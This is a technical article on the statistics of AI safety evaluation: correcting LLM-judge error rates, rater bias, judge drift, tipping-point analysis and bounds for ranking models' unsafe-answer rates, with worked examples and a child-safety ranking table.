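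The wrong allocation can waste labels. On breast cancer data, sampling by the classifier's score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's exam accuracy from 200 labels, using groups based on the model's stated confidence. Some groups were tiny, so labeling the same number of answers in each group gave a typical error of 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 points when the number was proportional to group size.

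### What labelling only flagged answers leaves out

The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only flagged answers. The paper recommends multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are unsafe. In the running example, precision is 79.6% on A and 44.1% on B, so the corrected rates are 7.2% and 4.5%. These rates put the two models in the right order, and the method needs few labels. With 200 flagged answers labelled per model, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1.7 to 3.7 points.

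This correction removes false alarms but counts every missed harm as a safe answer. It therefore estimates sθ, the true harm rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, and can rank models wrongly if that sensitivity differs between them. In the jailbreak answers that Wan and colleagues labelled in full, Llama 3 gave a slightly larger number of harmful answers than Llama 2, but the correction would make it look safer because the HarmBench classifier missed more of its harmful answers.

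Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Choi and colleagues give bounds that show how little we can learn from selective labels alone. If people label all 1,020 of B's flagged answers and find 450 unsafe, B's true unsafe rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 94.3%, depending on how many of the 8,980 unflagged answers are unsafe.

Labeling a random sample of unflagged answers narrows this range quickly. If people label 250 of B's unflagged answers and find no more than two unsafe, missed harms make up at most about 2.3% of all B's answers, with 95% confidence. They would have to make up at least 2.7% to reverse the order of A and B, ignoring the sampling error in the 2.7% figure.

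### When the raters are biased too

All these methods move the judge's average towards the human average, so they reproduce any bias in the human labels. Suppose raters label A's answers correctly but mistake 4% of B's safe answers for unsafe, perhaps because B gives fake recipes they can't check. They would call 8.8% of B's answers unsafe instead of 5%. PPI and the Rogan-Gladen correction, with labels from both models, would then put B's unsafe rate 0.8 points above A's. More labels from the same raters would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

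Raters often disagree in safety tests. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, two safety experts labelled 270 answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.692, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both experts called about 72% of the answers unsafe, as the final labels did, they disagreed on roughly 12% of them, close to the 13% on which the judge disagreed with the final labels.

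In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.64 on a sample of 3,000 answers. Kappa rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. *IndicSafe* attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but such a small rise only weakly supports that explanation.

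The label for a borderline answer can depend on which raters see it. If 60% of possible raters would call an answer unsafe, a majority of three raters would still call it safe about 35% of the time. The DICES-990 dataset, which *SimBench* (2025) describes, reduces this problem with about 72 ratings per question on 990 chatbot conversations.

Ratings can also differ between groups of people. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), women gave generated images an average harm rating of 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, and men gave 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. The differences may not be the same for text.

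If one team labels model A's answers and another labels model B's, a difference between the teams will look like a difference between the models. Testers can avoid this by mixing the answers and assigning them to raters at random. They can also hide from raters which model wrote each answer, as *SARSteer* (2025) did in a study of safeguards for audio models. The style of the model's family will still be visible in the answers.

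The evidence on whether style biases human labels is mixed. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to notice factual errors in them. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) cites psychological research showing that people can mistake text that is easy to process for text that is true. But human safety labels hardly changed when Eiras and colleagues had answers rewritten as stories or news. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language-model judges chose sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time.

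An answer's style may mislead raters less when they judge whether it complies with a harmful request than when they judge whether its instructions would work. If the definition of "unsafe" depends on whether the instructions would work, testers should have specialists relabel a random sample of each model's answers, then compare the raters' error rates between models.

### When the model or the judge changes

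Suppose B's developer releases a new version that refuses more briefly, and the judge's false-positive rate falls from 6% to 2%. The true unsafe rate is still 5%, but the flagged rate falls from 10.2% to 6.4%. Testers who keep using the old error rates would calculate an unsafe rate of (6.4 − 6)/0.84, or about 0.5%, and wrongly report a tenfold improvement.

Testers can detect the shift in the judge's average error by labeling answers from the new version. If the old calibration set had 500 answers, they would need about 90 new labels for a 50% chance of detecting the shift and about 360 for an 80% chance.

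A new judge needs fresh human labels too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that a small Qwen3 judge changed 32% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places, while several MiniMax judges changed 12% to 15%.

Another problem is that testers who monitor a model continuously may stop labelling as soon as an interval looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated repeated checking by recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 agent runs. Every interval contained the true success rate in only 53.5% of simulations. A method designed for repeated checking achieved this in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. The method's guarantee applies only to a model that doesn't change, so testers must start again after an update.

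### Reporting a tipping point

A tipping-point analysis asks how different the judge's error rates would have to be for the reported order to be wrong. In the running example, the judge flags 10.2% of B's answers and 9.04% of A's, so B looks less safe by 1.16 points. If the models were equally unsafe and the judge had the same sensitivity on both, false alarms would have to explain the whole difference:

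tipping point = (pB − pA)/(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true unsafe rate the two models would share. With a sensitivity of 0.90, θ can be at most about 10%, so the tipping point is between 1.2 and 1.3 points whatever the false-positive rate on A. If the false-positive rate on B exceeds the rate on A by more than this, A is the less safe model.

With 10,000 prompts per model, testers should also allow for sampling error. If the judge's false-positive rate is less than about 0.4 points higher on B than on A, B is significantly less safe. If it is more than about 2.1 points higher, A is significantly less safe. Between those values, testers can't tell which model is less safe.

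The testers could publish this note beside the ranking:

The judge flagged 10.2% of B's answers and 9.0% of A's. If its sensitivity is the same on both models, this ranking is wrong when its false-positive rate is more than about 1.2 points higher on B. On 500 labelled answers per model, the false-positive rate was 4 points higher on B (95% interval 1.5 to 6.5).

The whole interval is above the tipping point, so the ranking is probably wrong. With 200 labels per model, the interval would run from about 0 to 8 points, and testers could only say that the order is uncertain. If the difference equaled the tipping point, they would need more than 1,200 safe answers per model for a 50% chance of distinguishing it from zero.

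The order could also reverse if the judge's sensitivity differed between the models. If its false-positive rate were 2% on both models and it caught 90% of B's unsafe answers, it would have to catch fewer than 78% of A's for this to happen.

The next table gives tipping points for the child-safety ranking. It treats the three-judge panel as a single judge and ignores sampling error. Each row compares a model with the one directly above it. The figures in the false-positive column hold only if the panel makes no other mistakes on either model. Those in the sensitivity column hold only if the panel's only mistakes are missed harms from the model above.

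| Model | Failure rate | False-positive rate on this model that would produce a tie | Sensitivity on the model above that would produce a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% | 4.8% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 15.8% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% | 13.0% | 68% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 33.1% | 1.8% | 96% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% | 0.7% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | 36.7% | 58% |

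False alarms alone would have to be very common to explain GPT-5.4's last place. If both kinds of error favoured the same model, smaller differences than those in the table would be enough to explain it.

Unlike the random label flips in *XL-SafetyBench*, a tipping point shows how much uneven error it would take to change the order.

### Bounds and assumed ranges

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without labels, a judge's verdicts alone don't narrow the range of possible true rates. The true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. Adding more judges doesn't help if their errors can depend on each other in arbitrary ways.

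The range narrows if testers can assume a minimum sensitivity, a, and a maximum false-positive rate, F:

(p − F)/(1 − F) ≤ θ ≤ p/a

A negative lower limit becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. With maximum sensitivities and minimum false-positive rates as well, testers can narrow the range further by putting the extreme values into the Rogan-Gladen formula. These are the results for the running example, where the true rates are 8% for A and 5% for B:

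| Assumption about the judge on each model | Range for A | Range for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Sensitivity at least 85%, false-positive rate at most 8% | 1.1–10.6% | 2.4–12.0% |
| Sensitivity 85–95%, false-positive rate 1–3% | 6.6–9.6% | 7.8–11.0% |

The second row is correct but doesn't settle the order of A and B, because their ranges overlap. The third row has narrower ranges, but B's range excludes its true rate because the judge's false-positive rate on B is 6%. Testers could easily make this mistake if they chose the range after validating the judge only on A.

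Worst-case bounds allow for a judge that is too harsh on one model and too lenient on the other, so they often fail to separate models. Tipping points concern only the difference in error rates, so error that the judge makes equally on both models matters much less. But testers still need labels from both models, or some other evidence, to tell whether the actual difference is above or below the tipping point.

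One-sided judge errors don't bound a comparison, though some papers treat them as if they did. In *SARSteer*, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 500 answers as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. The paper concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds and that its safeguard's benefit is, if anything, underestimated. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't bound the true difference. If the judge raised more false alarms on the unprotected model than on the protected one, the measured benefit could be too large.

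When several models' ranges overlap, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a set of possible ranks for each model, as Chatzi and colleagues do. In 1,000 simulations with biased estimates, each model's set always contained its true rank, while ranking the models by the midpoints of their ranges never recovered the full order.

Constrained estimation combines a few human labels with an assumed range for each of the judge's error rates. Shen and colleagues set each range from the human labels, so it is wide when labels are scarce and narrows as they accumulate. If the assumed rates are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data doesn't remove. The assumed false-positive rate matters most when harms are rare. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) warns that a significance test based on wrong ranges may produce more false findings than its stated error rate allows.
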